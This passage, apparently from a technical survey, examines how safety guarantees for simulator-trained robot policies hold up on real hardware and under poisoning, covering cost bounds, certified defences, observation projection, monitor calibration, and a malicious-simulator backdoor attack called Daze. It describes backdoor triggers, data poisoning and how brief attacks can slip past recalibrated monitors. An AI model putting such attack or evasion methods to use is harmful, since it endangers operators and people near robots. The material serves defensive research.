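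As and colleagues also construct an example in which a tiny error is enough to break the budget. The robot moves once, either to a state that is rewarding but unsafe or to a harmless one, and then stays there. If its preferred action leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.51 in every simulator variant and 0.52 in reality, and γ is 0.99, the cost is 50.49 in simulation and 51.48 in reality. With a budget of exactly 50.49, the policy meets the budget in simulation but exceeds it on the real machine. Domain randomisation does not help, because every variant has the same error. For these numbers L is 100 and the bound is exactly 51.48, so no general bound based on the same quantities could be lower.

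### Estimating the error without the machine

Engineers can measure the simulated cost before deployment, but not L or D̄, which depend on the real machine. SPiDR, the training method that As and colleagues built on their bound, therefore adds a penalty to the cost at each step. Ideally, the penalty would be γL/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between any simulator variant and reality. They prove that a policy that meets its budget under this penalised cost in simulation also meets it on the machine.

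Since nobody can compute the ideal penalty in advance, SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. It gives the same state and action to several variants of the simulator, measures the variance of their predicted next states, and multiplies it by a constant that the engineers choose. The trained policy avoids situations where the variants disagree, including any that are harmless in reality. The next section covers trials by As and colleagues on a race car and a four-legged robot.

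The substitute assumes that the real machine behaves much like the randomised mixture of simulators, that the possible states lie within a bounded region, and that the predictions for each action have some minimum spread. Even then, the proved limit on the distance includes a separate term for mismatch that adding simulators cannot remove. For example, if every simulator leaves out the wet patch by the loading door, their predictions will match but all be wrong.

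### What the bound leaves out

The bound holds for any fixed policy, including a backdoored one, but only the dynamics may differ between simulator and machine. The cost function and the distribution of starting states must be the same in both, and the policy must receive the true state. Poisoning can violate each of these conditions.

If an attacker has tampered with the cost signal, the bound limits the false cost rather than the true one. Suppose the signal hides the cost of unsafe steps that make up a tenth of the robot's weighted time. With γ at 0.99, the true simulated cost is 10 higher than the recorded one, so the limit on the real cost should also be 10 higher. The operator can't make this correction without knowing the true cost function.

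A trigger can make the bound fail even when the cost signal is accurate. If PNAct's arrangement of vases is more common in the warehouse than in the simulated layouts, the starting states no longer match. If the attacker alters the camera image, the policy acts on something other than the true state. A low simulated cost without the trigger is then no evidence of a low cost with it.

If an attacker tampers with the simulator's physics, the inequality still holds, but D̄ becomes larger wherever the false physics differs from reality. An operator who doesn't know about the tampering will use too small a value for D̄. SPiDR's estimate would also be too small if the attacker had changed all the variants in the same way, because they would still agree with each other. A later section covers malicious simulators as a separate attack.

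### Certificates from noisy training

The work by As and colleagues deals with accidental errors in simulators. To protect against deliberate changes to the training data, Shijie Liu and colleagues propose MuCD, a certified defence for policies that learn from recordings, in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two units of tampering. A transition is a single recorded step, consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. A trajectory is a whole recorded run. An attacker who edits a finished dataset changes individual transitions. An attacker who interferes during data collection can change everything that follows in the same run, so they count the affected trajectories instead. In both cases the attacker may add, delete or alter up to k units.

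MuCD offers two guarantees, each of which holds with a stated probability:

- The guarantee on single actions says that, in a given state, the policy trained on poisoned data takes the same action as the policy trained on clean data.
- The guarantee on total reward says that the expected reward of the poisoned policy does not fall below a computed floor.

Both rest on differential privacy, a technique originally meant to protect people whose records are in a dataset. Training limits the influence of each record and adds random noise to every update of the network's weights. As a result, a few changed records have little effect on the probability of ending up with any particular policy. Let J be the expected total reward after training on clean data and J′ the expected total after poisoning. If the total always lies between 0 and b, then

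e^(−ε) × (J − bδ) ≤ J′ ≤ e^ε × J + bδ.

Here ε and δ describe how well the noise hides the changes. ε shrinks with more noise and grows with k. Liu and colleagues derive a second version from Rényi differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy, and this version gave stronger guarantees in all their tests.

The tests used two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with continuous actions. Each dataset had two million transitions. For every setting, the team trained 50 policies with different random noise. In the Atari games, these policies voted on each action. The table shows the average number of poisoned trajectories an action could tolerate for policies trained with DQN, a standard algorithm. It also includes *COPA*, the earlier certificate.

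| Game and method | Average reward on clean data | Poisoned trajectories tolerated per action |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | No certificate |
| Freeway, MuCD, noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway, MuCD, noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | No certificate |
| Breakout, MuCD, noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout, MuCD, noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
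| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

Protecting a policy against poisoning lowers its performance. In Breakout, making a policy tolerate 17 poisoned trajectories out of 3,648 reduces its reward by 30%, even without an attack.

MuCD could guarantee at least half of the clean total reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned in Freeway (about 70 of 976) and 2.05% in Breakout. Liu and colleagues give 0.008% and 0.0075% for COPA. These figures should be compared with care, because a single trajectory is already 0.1% of the Freeway dataset, so COPA's figure must refer to a much larger dataset. COPA also certified only the first 400 of 2,000 steps in Freeway, because its search through possible runs grows too quickly.

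In HalfCheetah, the noisy policies earned 87.0 on clean data at noise level 2. With 10% of the trajectories poisoned, the certified floor was 48.76. Liu and colleagues tested two attacks on the rewards in 10% of the trajectories. One replaced them with random numbers, and the other flipped their signs. The policies still earned averages of 79.73 and 68.49 respectively, well above the floor. Neither attack planted a trigger, so the results show how the policies perform under general degradation but don't test backdoors.

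### Whether the guarantees cover cost and new dynamics

MuCD certifies a lower bound on reward but does not certify cost, so it offers little protection against a backdoor like PNAct, which raises both together. The right-hand half of the inequality suggests how a cost certificate might work, because total cost also lies between zero and a known maximum. Suppose that training on clean data gives an expected cost of 20 over 1,000 steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. After poisoning, the expected cost could be at most 23.1, which is within a budget of 25. With ε = 0.5, the limit would be 34.0, which is over the budget. Liu and colleagues neither state nor test such a certificate, and they did not use a safe RL algorithm.

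The theory is more encouraging about changes in dynamics. The inequality describes the training procedure, so it holds in whatever environment the policies later run, including a real warehouse. Its numerical reward floor does not carry over, because J. Liu and colleagues estimated it from 500 runs in the game, ten for each of the 50 policies. If clean training earns less reward on the machine than in the simulator, the floor drops too, and the operator needs hardware runs to find out how far.

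The same reasoning applies to triggers. If policies trained on clean data ignore a certain sign in the warehouse, a policy trained on slightly poisoned data cannot, on average, behave much worse when it sees that sign. This would limit backdoors even if nobody knew the trigger. The limit holds only if the attacker changed at most k records and the defender ran the training with sound software, so it does not cover PNAct's attacker, who controls the whole training run.

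J and J′ are also averages over all the policies that noisy training might produce, so a company that installs a single policy may get one that is worse than the average. The guarantee on actions avoids this by using the vote of all 50 policies, but a robot would then have to run 50 networks for every decision. That guarantee also requires a certificate for each new state the robot reaches. Liu and colleagues define it for a fixed list of possible actions, whereas robots usually control their motors with continuous commands. For HalfCheetah, their paper reports only the guarantee on reward.

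### Projection onto clean observations

MuCD works during training, so an operator who has downloaded a finished policy cannot use it. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offers this operator a defence with a guarantee. The defence cleans each observation before the policy receives it.

The defence relies on clean observations varying in some directions and hardly at all in others. A robot might have an unused sensor channel that always reads zero. An attacker could train the policy to misbehave whenever that channel reads 255, and no ordinary test would reveal it. The defence records observations in a place known to be free of triggers and calculates the directions in which they vary most, much as in principal component analysis. These directions form the "safe subspace". During operation, the defence projects every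 observation onto this subspace, which removes everything outside it. The unused channel goes back to zero, so the policy never receives the trigger.

Bharti and colleagues tested this on two Atari games. In a version of Boxing represented as 32 numbers from the console's memory, the trigger was an unused byte. In Breakout, it was a 6-by-6-pixel square in a corner of the image. With enough clean samples, the protected policies regained their clean performance in both games, even with the trigger present. Boxing needed at most about two dozen samples, while Breakout needed tens of thousands. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a later study of control programs for mobile phone networks, makes the same assumption about triggers and reports full recovery with only eight clean samples.

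The theorem behind the defence limits how much reward the protected policy can lose compared with an optimal policy that faces no trigger:

lost reward ≤ M/(1 − γ)² × √(leftover variance) + estimation error.

M measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change as the observation changes. The leftover variance is how much clean observations vary in the directions the defence discards. The estimation error shrinks as the operator collects more clean samples, but halving it takes four times as many.

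In Boxing, the leftover variance is practically zero because the unused byte never changes, but physical sensors always have some noise. Suppose γ is 0.99, M is 1 and the defence discards one sensor channel whose readings have a standard deviation of 0.01. The first term is then 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Bharti and colleagues assume a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so 100 is the most any policy could earn, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The defence might still work on such a robot, but the operator would have to rely on experiments to show it.

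The guarantee also depends on the trigger lying entirely outside the safe subspace. According to *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), a trigger that resembles ordinary game content survives the projection, and the backdoored policy still responds to it. PNAct's vases would probably survive too, since vases sometimes appear in those positions anyway. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge both this assumption and the need for clean samples as limitations.

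The theorem covers reward but not cost. Its proof relies mainly on the reward at each step being between 0 and 1, so a similar limit should hold for a cost in the same range. That would limit how far the cost can move from the unprotected policy's cost when no trigger is present. The operator would still have to check that this starting cost is within budget.

A change in dynamics is harder to handle for this defence than for MuCD, because the theorem assumes that the clean samples and the later operation come from the same environment. If engineers collect the samples in a simulator, vibration and glare on the real robot may vary in directions that were constant in the simulation. The projection would delete those directions and any useful information in them. Bharti and colleagues suggest that the owner of a self-driving car could test it for a few days in an enclosed facility. Those samples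 would at least come from the right sensors, but the roads outside would still have to produce similar observations.

### How a run-time monitor loses its calibration

Monitors that compare a policy with its own clean runs have a similar problem. In the drift score of Yu and colleagues, each action adds ½z², where z is the number of standard deviations between the action's current probability and its average in clean runs.

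In the clean runs used for calibration, z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is half of z², and the average of z² is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the average score is ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5. Suppose the robot moves from the simulator to a worn warehouse floor, where the mean shifts by one standard deviation and the standard deviation doubles. Even without an attack, the average score becomes ½ × (1² + 2²) = 2.5, five times as high.

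The shift also causes more false alarms. Before it, the monitor's 95th-percentile threshold allows about 50 false alarms in 1,000 clean deliveries. If the monitor judged each delivery by a single value of z with a bell-shaped distribution, the threshold would be 1.92, and about 38% of clean deliveries would exceed it after the shift. Averaging the score over a long run would make false alarms even more frequent. Random variation largely cancels out, so the threshold lies only slightly above 0.5. After the shift the average is near 2.5, so almost every clean run would set off an alarm.

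The operator could recalibrate the monitor with clean runs on the real machine. This would bring false alarms back to 5% but make attacks harder to detect. In the previous section's example, a rise in the probability of turning left to 0.40 added 8 to the score. After the shift, the mean is 0.25 instead of 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.10 instead of 0.05. A probability of 0.40 is now only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and adds 1.1, which is less than the threshold of 1.92. A long attack might still noticeably raise the average of a whole run, but a brief one, such as a single swerve into the forklift lane, could go undetected.

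The bound from As and colleagues does not help with this, because it limits expected cost and not how far the action probabilities drift.

### Whether an environment can resist poisoning

All the defences discussed so far change the training, the policy or its inputs. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) asks whether some environments are hard to poison even when the learner has no defence. The attacker in the paper changes only the rewards and wants the learner to adopt a particular target policy.

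The analysis covers linear Markov decision processes, in which a list of numbers, the features, describes each combination of state and action. Rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on these features. An environment is attackable if an attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

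Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that whether reward poisoning can succeed depends on the solution to one optimisation problem. The problem is to find a false reward function that gives the target policy's action the largest possible lead in long-term reward over every other action, in every state the target policy visits. The false rewards must equal the true ones whenever the learner takes the target action, and must stay within a size limit.

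If the largest lead is positive, the environment is attackable. The learner soon prefers the target policy and rarely departs from it, so the attacker rarely has to change a reward. If the largest lead is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the environment intrinsically robust. A successful attacker would then have to keep changing rewards, and the total amount of tampering would grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

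The same robot can be vulnerable to an attacker who wants one behaviour and robust against one who wants another. Suppose a robot has three speeds and its reward is a constant plus some multiple of its speed. A straight line is always highest at one end, so no false reward of this form can make the medium speed the best choice. An attacker who wants the robot to go fast only needs to make the reward increase with speed. If the learner instead gave each speed its own reward, the attacker could also make the medium speed the best choice, as long as the limit on the attack's size allowed it.

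Vulnerability therefore depends on the environment as well as the learner, but in this theory the environment includes the features used to describe it. Experiments by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues support this. They used a neural network to learn features for three simulated tasks, which were HalfCheetah, a car climbing a hill, and a pendulum. Repeated training on the same task produced different features, which led to different verdicts on whether the task was vulnerable. The team collected 100 learned versions for each verdict and attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes. In HalfCheetah, for example, the attacker wanted the robot to run backwards.

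When the test predicted that the attack would succeed, the learner adopted the attacker's behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. When it predicted robustness, the attack still succeeded in 7% to 12% of cases, a high error rate for anyone who relies on the prediction instead of a defence. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues conclude that intrinsic robustness is a strong safeguard in applied systems. They also caution that the prediction concerns the learned features and may not hold for the original environment, and their results support this caution more than the conclusion.

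"Robust" also means only that an attacker must make large total changes to the reward. The theory suits an attacker who must keep changes small, perhaps to avoid detection. Someone who supplies the whole simulator can change the reward at every step and may not care about the total. The theorem also does not cover Lagrangian methods for safe RL, which keep changing the weight given to cost and so change the learner's objective during training. An attacker could also leave the reward alone and falsify the cost.

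If a policy is trained entirely in simulation, the test result only needs to hold in the simulator, because the poisoning happens there and the simulator's dynamics determine whether it succeeds. But if the robot keeps learning in the warehouse, the engineers would have to repeat the test with the real dynamics, which they know only approximately.

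## Trials that compare the same policy in simulation and on hardware

The bound on real cost depends on quantities that engineers seldom know before they deploy a robot. They can learn more by running the same policy in simulation and on the robot, then comparing the costs. None of the trials below involved an attacker, so they show only how well simulated safety predicts physical safety without tampering. When a defence has been tested only in simulation, its physical safety is at least this uncertain.

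### SPiDR on a race car and a four-legged robot

SPiDR, a method developed by As and colleagues, penalises actions on which simulator variants disagree. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained every policy entirely in simulation, then ran five trials of each policy on the car or ten on the Go1.

The car had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The cost was 1 for each time step outside the arena and equal to the car's kinetic energy for each step inside an obstacle's area. Unlike Safety Gym's cost of 0 or 1 per step, this cost was higher for a fast collision than for a gentle touch. A motion-capture system tracked the car's position accurately, so the team could calculate the real cost.

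The Go1 had to follow commands to walk forwards, walk sideways or turn, and every policy received the same sequence of commands. A time step received a cost of 1 if any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. Large joint movements can make the legs hit each other, which may damage the robot or make it fall. As and colleagues chose this cost because the robot measures its joint angles reliably. However, the cost doesn't directly measure falls or damage, so a robot could stay within the budget and still fall.

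On both machines, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR's policies met it in both. The violations were dramatic according to As and colleagues, who show the hardware costs in charts without stating the values. They repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm, PPO, and found the same pattern.

SPiDR's caution did little to reduce its reward. On the Go1, its policies and the domain-randomised ones lost similar amounts of reward when they moved from the simulator to the robot. On the car, SPiDR's policies got more reward than the domain-randomised ones, which drove faster and often overshot the goal.

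The team also tested RAMU, an earlier safe RL method designed to tolerate errors in the simulator. Its policies followed the commands in 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial without falling. The 12% is presumably an average over policies trained from different random seeds, since ten trials of one policy cannot produce that rate. The team ran RAMU with its default settings, which train it in a single simulator without domain randomisation. They believe this is the main reason its policies fell, and they suggest combining the two methods in future work. The result is so far only weak evidence against RAMU's way of handling cost.

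A simpler remedy would be to train with a lower budget, in the hope that the real cost stays below the original one. As and colleagues tried this on the car with training budgets of 7.5 and 0. The real cost dropped but remained above the limit in both cases. One reason is that the algorithm did not reach zero cost during training. A lower budget also imposes the same extra caution everywhere, although the simulator is much less accurate in some situations than in others. Widening the domain randomisation did not help either. In a simulated version of the car task, the team extended the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policies still broke the limit in a more realistic simulator.

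SPiDR is meant to work without any data from the real machine, but As and colleagues used the machine to choose the size of its penalty. They recommend starting with a large penalty and reducing it over successive real trials until the cost comes close to the budget. The first deployment is safe if the initial penalty is large enough, and later trials recover lost reward. On the car, they compared penalty weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and found that 45 kept the cost within budget while the car still reached its goal. New trials with that weight would show whether the result was partly luck.

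Five trials are enough to detect a policy that fails most of the time, but they can easily miss rare failures. A policy that enters a hazard in one run out of ten would have a cost of zero in 59% of five-trial tests. The trials are therefore good evidence that domain randomisation alone can produce an unsafe policy, but weaker evidence that SPiDR's policies would stay within budget over months of deliveries.

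### Task success and safety can transfer separately

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a larger trial. The researchers trained a policy to steer a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, around obstacles, using a method that limits the average cost over the worst fraction of runs. They then ran 500 trials on the real robot in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulator.

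| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Safety rate | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Range of possible speed commands | 0.019 m/s | 0.020 m/s |
| Range of possible turning commands | 0.087 rad/s | 0.099 rad/s |

The robot failed at its task about six times as often as in simulation, but its safety rate hardly changed. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and delayed motor responses, and the stable safety rate to the policy's conservative training. The opposite happened on the Go1 with domain randomisation, where the robot lost no more reward than with SPiDR but exceeded its cost limit. Measuring reward on hardware is therefore a poor substitute for measuring cost directly.

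*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robot arms, warns of similar cases. An arm may place objects as accurately as it did in simulation but press on them too hard, or a safety mechanism may still intervene, but too late.

The last two rows of the table matter for defences that monitor a policy's actions. They show how wide a range of commands the verification method found for the policy. On the real robot, the range was 14% wider for turning and 5% wider for speed. If action probabilities generally change this little, a monitor calibrated in simulation might need only a small correction. But the width does not show whether the average command shifted, and the laboratory matched the simulator far more closely than a busy warehouse would.

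In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) report that their simulator-trained controllers transferred reliably to hardware, even under severe external disturbances. Their method includes a statistical check before deployment. They also write that policies trained only in simulation are often unsafe or unreliable on physical machines. These positive results all come from researchers testing their own methods, and such papers are more likely to appear when the method works.

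### Tests with a second simulator

Yuan and colleagues built safe-control-gym to make comparisons easier before researchers move to real robots. They acknowledge that real-robot experiments matter eventually, but chose simulation so that more researchers could take part. The suite contains a cart that balances a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Researchers can disturb the machine's commands, measurements and inertia, and push it with simulated wind.

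A later thesis, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, used the suite to compare reinforcement learning methods on three measures of safety: whether they keep to their limits, how robust they are, and how well they transfer. It makes sense to measure transfer separately because a policy that tolerates every disturbance in the suite may still meet a different one on the machine. Simulated wind and noise stand in for real faults, so the results depend on how well researchers chose them.

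Tests between simulators can still give a useful warning. As and colleagues trained policies in one set of simulators and evaluated them in another that differed in ways the training had not covered. In a walking task, they changed the length of the robot's torso. In the race car task, the training simulator ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground, while the evaluation simulator included them. Ordinary domain randomisation exceeded the cost limit in all six tasks, while SPiDR stayed within it every time. The hardware trials gave the same result on both machines.

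The second simulator predicted real performance less well for RAMU. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four simulated benchmark tasks that involved a balancing pole or walking and running robots, but it fell in most trials on the real Go1. The tasks were not identical, so this is not a strict paired comparison, but it shows that extrapolating from a set of simulated tasks to a robot is risky.

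### Policies that keep learning on the machine

Some engineers let a simulator-trained policy keep learning after deployment, which can reduce the performance gap. The policy must then stay safe while it tries new actions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the cost during this learning for its method, SOOPER.

SOOPER needs a cautious backup policy that is already safe on the real machine. Engineers might train this policy in simulation or from recordings. The robot also learns a model that predicts its next state and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Before each action, SOOPER calculates

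cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic future cost.

The future cost is the estimated cost of taking the proposed action and then handing control to the backup policy. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

For instance, the delivery robot may have a budget of 25 and a discounted cost so far of 12. At step 69, with γ at 0.99, future costs count for about half. If the pessimistic future cost is 20, the total is 22 and the robot can try its new action. If it is 30, the total is 27 and the backup policy takes over. As the robot gathers data, the extra cost added for model uncertainty shrinks, and the robot can try more actions.

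Most training takes place inside the learned model, where a run ends as soon as the backup policy would have to intervene. The policy being trained then receives only a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would have earned from that point. This encourages it to outperform the backup without triggering an intervention.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot meets its budget in every episode of learning. The proof assumes that the real dynamics are smooth and change at rates within known limits, that the noise has a bell-shaped distribution, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct. They report that experiments on real hardware support the guarantee.

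The backup policy is also the weak point if there might be an attacker. A downloaded backup policy may have a backdoor, so an operator cannot assume that it is safe in every state. If it does have one, SOOPER would hand control to it in exactly the situations that SOOPER classifies as dangerous. A false cost signal would also make the running total too low.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes a policy that estimates its operating conditions and adjusts how much risk it takes. The paper claims theoretical proofs of safety despite errors in the simulator. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a 2025 method called Safe Continual Domain Adaptation kept average costs under control in robot experiments. The method trains a policy across varied simulators, then penalises changes to the weights that matter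 most to that policy.

*What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a Go1 and a race car. Common default settings, such as discarding earlier experience and learning only from new data, could make learning unstable. The runs tested whether learning improved steadily but did not test a cost limit. *SLowRL* (2026) reduces the time a four-legged robot spends learning on hardware by adjusting only a small part of the policy. A safety filter switches the robot to a recovery policy when necessary, and the paper reports substantially fewer failures.

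Each update also creates a new policy, and earlier safety test results may not apply to it. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, describe a method called Dejavu that checks each new simulator-trained policy before deployment, using only recordings of an older, safe policy running on the real system.

The check uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. If the old policy turned left with probability 0.2 in some state and the new one would do so with probability 0.4, the cost that followed a left turn there counts double. The weights multiply over successive steps. The statistical test lets the operator look at the evidence as often as necessary without weakening the guarantee, which covers an unlimited series of updates however inaccurate the simulator is.

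Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators. A guarantee that does not depend on the simulator would be valuable to a warehouse operator, but it relies on recordings of the old policy at work. If no trigger appeared in those recordings, they contain no evidence of how a backdoored new policy would respond to one.

### The same driving scenarios in a simulator and on a track

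For vehicles, researchers can compare individual scenarios as well as average costs, counting how many simulated failures recur in reality and how many simulated passes become failures. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, warns of errors in both directions. A simulator that is easier than reality gives false confidence, while one that produces failures that wouldn't occur in reality leads engineers to look for faults the vehicle doesn't have.

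*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) is an early example with a full-size car, a Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving system Apollo. The researchers built a detailed simulation of a real test track. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy pedestrian along the same path. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

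The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, of which 2% were unsafe, and chose seven to test on the track. In the two versions that had been unsafe in simulation, 5 of 8 real runs were unsafe, including one collision. In the five that had been safe, 1 of 15 real runs was unsafe. In that run the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulator had predicted a minimum distance of 5.85 metres.

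When one of the unsafe versions was repeated on the track, two runs were unsafe and two were safe, with minimum distances from 2.06 to 6.19 metres, so a single real run cannot confirm or refute a simulated failure. The researchers also chose the seven versions deliberately, partly according to what the track equipment could reproduce, so the shares do not estimate how often simulated failures recur in general. More runs would have taken a lot of staff time, since eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

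*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares simulation and hardware in more detail, using a small indoor car. It tests two driving systems, neither of which uses reinforcement learning. The first is a neural network trained on recorded laps of the real track to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The second detects obstacles with a laser-like depth sensor, plans a route and follows it.

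Besides full simulation and real driving, the team tried two combinations. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved around the room but received simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality tests, it received real sensor data with simulated objects added. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Scenario | Driving system | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real driving |
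|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | Camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on straights | Depth sensor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles at and after a turn | Camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles at and after a turn | Depth sensor | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
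| Unfamiliar room | Depth sensor | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The table gives the number of failed runs. None of the five simulated failures recurred on the real car. Seven of the 24 runs that passed in simulation (29%) had a counterpart that failed on the real car. The comparison pairs runs by scenario and driving system because no real run exactly repeated a particular simulated one.

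Sensing explains more of the disagreement than movement does. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, its failures on the real car dropped from 4 of 8 to none. The simulator's sensor data had been too clean to expose the system's detection errors. The mixed-reality tests, which kept the real sensor data, had the same number of failures as real driving in all six rows. The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Under the same throttle commands it travelled 30% farther, and its left turns were much tighter.

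This matters for any defence that works on observations. A filter or monitor that has only received simulated images has not been tested on real ones, which caused most of the trouble here. Mixed reality could be a cheaper intermediate step, because researchers could insert a simulated trigger into a real camera image while the car drove around an otherwise empty room. This would not show whether a physical trigger worked, since the inserted one would not depend on real lighting or printing.

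The share of simulated failures that recurred on hardware was 5 of 8 in one study and 0 of 5 in the other, so there is no general conversion rate from simulated to real failures. The 2020 study tested a single scene with a full-size car and a purpose-built simulation. The small car's five simulated failures all came from one driving system in one scenario. That system was trained on real images, so the simulator's images may have been less like its training data than what it saw on the real car.

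A defence that searches a simulator for triggers, as Plan2Cleanse does, might find sequences that do no harm on the real machine and miss harmful ones that do nothing in the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes to count a failure as valid only if it occurs in three different simulators. This rule should remove failures caused by the peculiarities of one simulator. However, it cannot recover failures that no simulator reproduces, and it discards real failures that only one simulator is accurate enough to reproduce.

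Engineers in industry report similar problems. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, participants described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce. They judged a simulator's realism by the purpose of the test. They also mentioned compressing neural networks for deployment and then repeating the simulated tests. A fair paired trial would have to use the compressed network both in simulation and on hardware, because the original might behave differently.

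### Agreement on ranking and agreement on failure rates

Simulation results can correctly show which of several policies is safest but still be badly wrong about how safe each one is. In this invented example, an operator tests three policies and accepts a failure rate of at most 5%.

| Policy | Failure rate in simulation | Failure rate on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 20% |
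| C | 4% | 40% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, with A the safest and C the least safe. The columns are also perfectly correlated, because each real rate is ten times the simulated one. But this tenfold difference changes the operator's decision, because all three policies are acceptable in simulation and none is acceptable on the machine.

Simulated failure rates can be nearly right and still rank two policies in the wrong order if the policies' rates are close. For example, if policy A fails in 4% of simulated runs and 5% of real ones, and policy B fails in 5% of simulated runs and 4% of real ones, each simulated rate is off by only one percentage point, but the policy that looks safer in simulation fails more often on hardware.

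In the small-car study, the simulator's ranking of the two systems was wrong by a much wider margin when there were obstacles at and after a turn. In simulation, the depth-sensor system never failed and the camera system always failed. On the real car, the depth-sensor system failed half the time and the camera system never failed.

Across all six rows of the table, the cars failed in 5 of 29 simulated runs (17%) and 7 of 29 real ones (24%). With so few runs, these rates look reasonably consistent, even though no simulated failure recurred in a real run. A comparison of simulators and machines should therefore report results for each policy and scenario as well as the totals. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) call for formal reasoning about how simulated and real outcomes align, and offer an example as a first step, in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based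 Testing*.

An operator choosing between two poisoning defences only needs the simulator to rank them correctly, but an operator deciding whether a defended robot may work near people needs to know its actual cost. Suppose that in simulation one defence reduces the cost under attack to 15 and another reduces it to 20, with a limit of 25. If every cost doubles on the real robot, the first defence is still better, but its cost of 30 exceeds the limit.

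## Backdoors learned in training and triggered on physical robots

A backdoor in a policy trained in simulation works on a physical robot only if the robot's sensors pick up the trigger and its motors and control software still carry out the attacker's response. Researchers have tested backdoors on wheeled robots trained by reinforcement learning and on robot arms trained from demonstrations.

### A simulator that plants the backdoor

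In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who writes and releases a simulator. A warehouse operator might download it, define a delivery task and train a policy. The attacker doesn't know the task or the training algorithm, and cannot read or change the rewards, because many operators compute them outside the simulator. According to Rathbun and colleagues, all earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning needed access to the rewards.

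The simulator receives the policy's actions and returns the next state. In an attack called Daze, the attacker can alter superficial details of that state, such as values in a camera image, and change how the simulator carries out some actions. The simulated physics stays correct. Daze affected about 3% of training steps in the two robot tasks described below.

Rathbun and colleagues prove, under a mild assumption about the task, that any policy that is optimal in Daze's malicious simulator gives the attacker's response whenever the trigger appears. They also prove that the same policy is optimal for the operator's task when the trigger is absent. Further training in that simulator therefore does not favour removing the backdoor. Trained policies are seldom exactly optimal, so the attack still needs to be tested in experiments.

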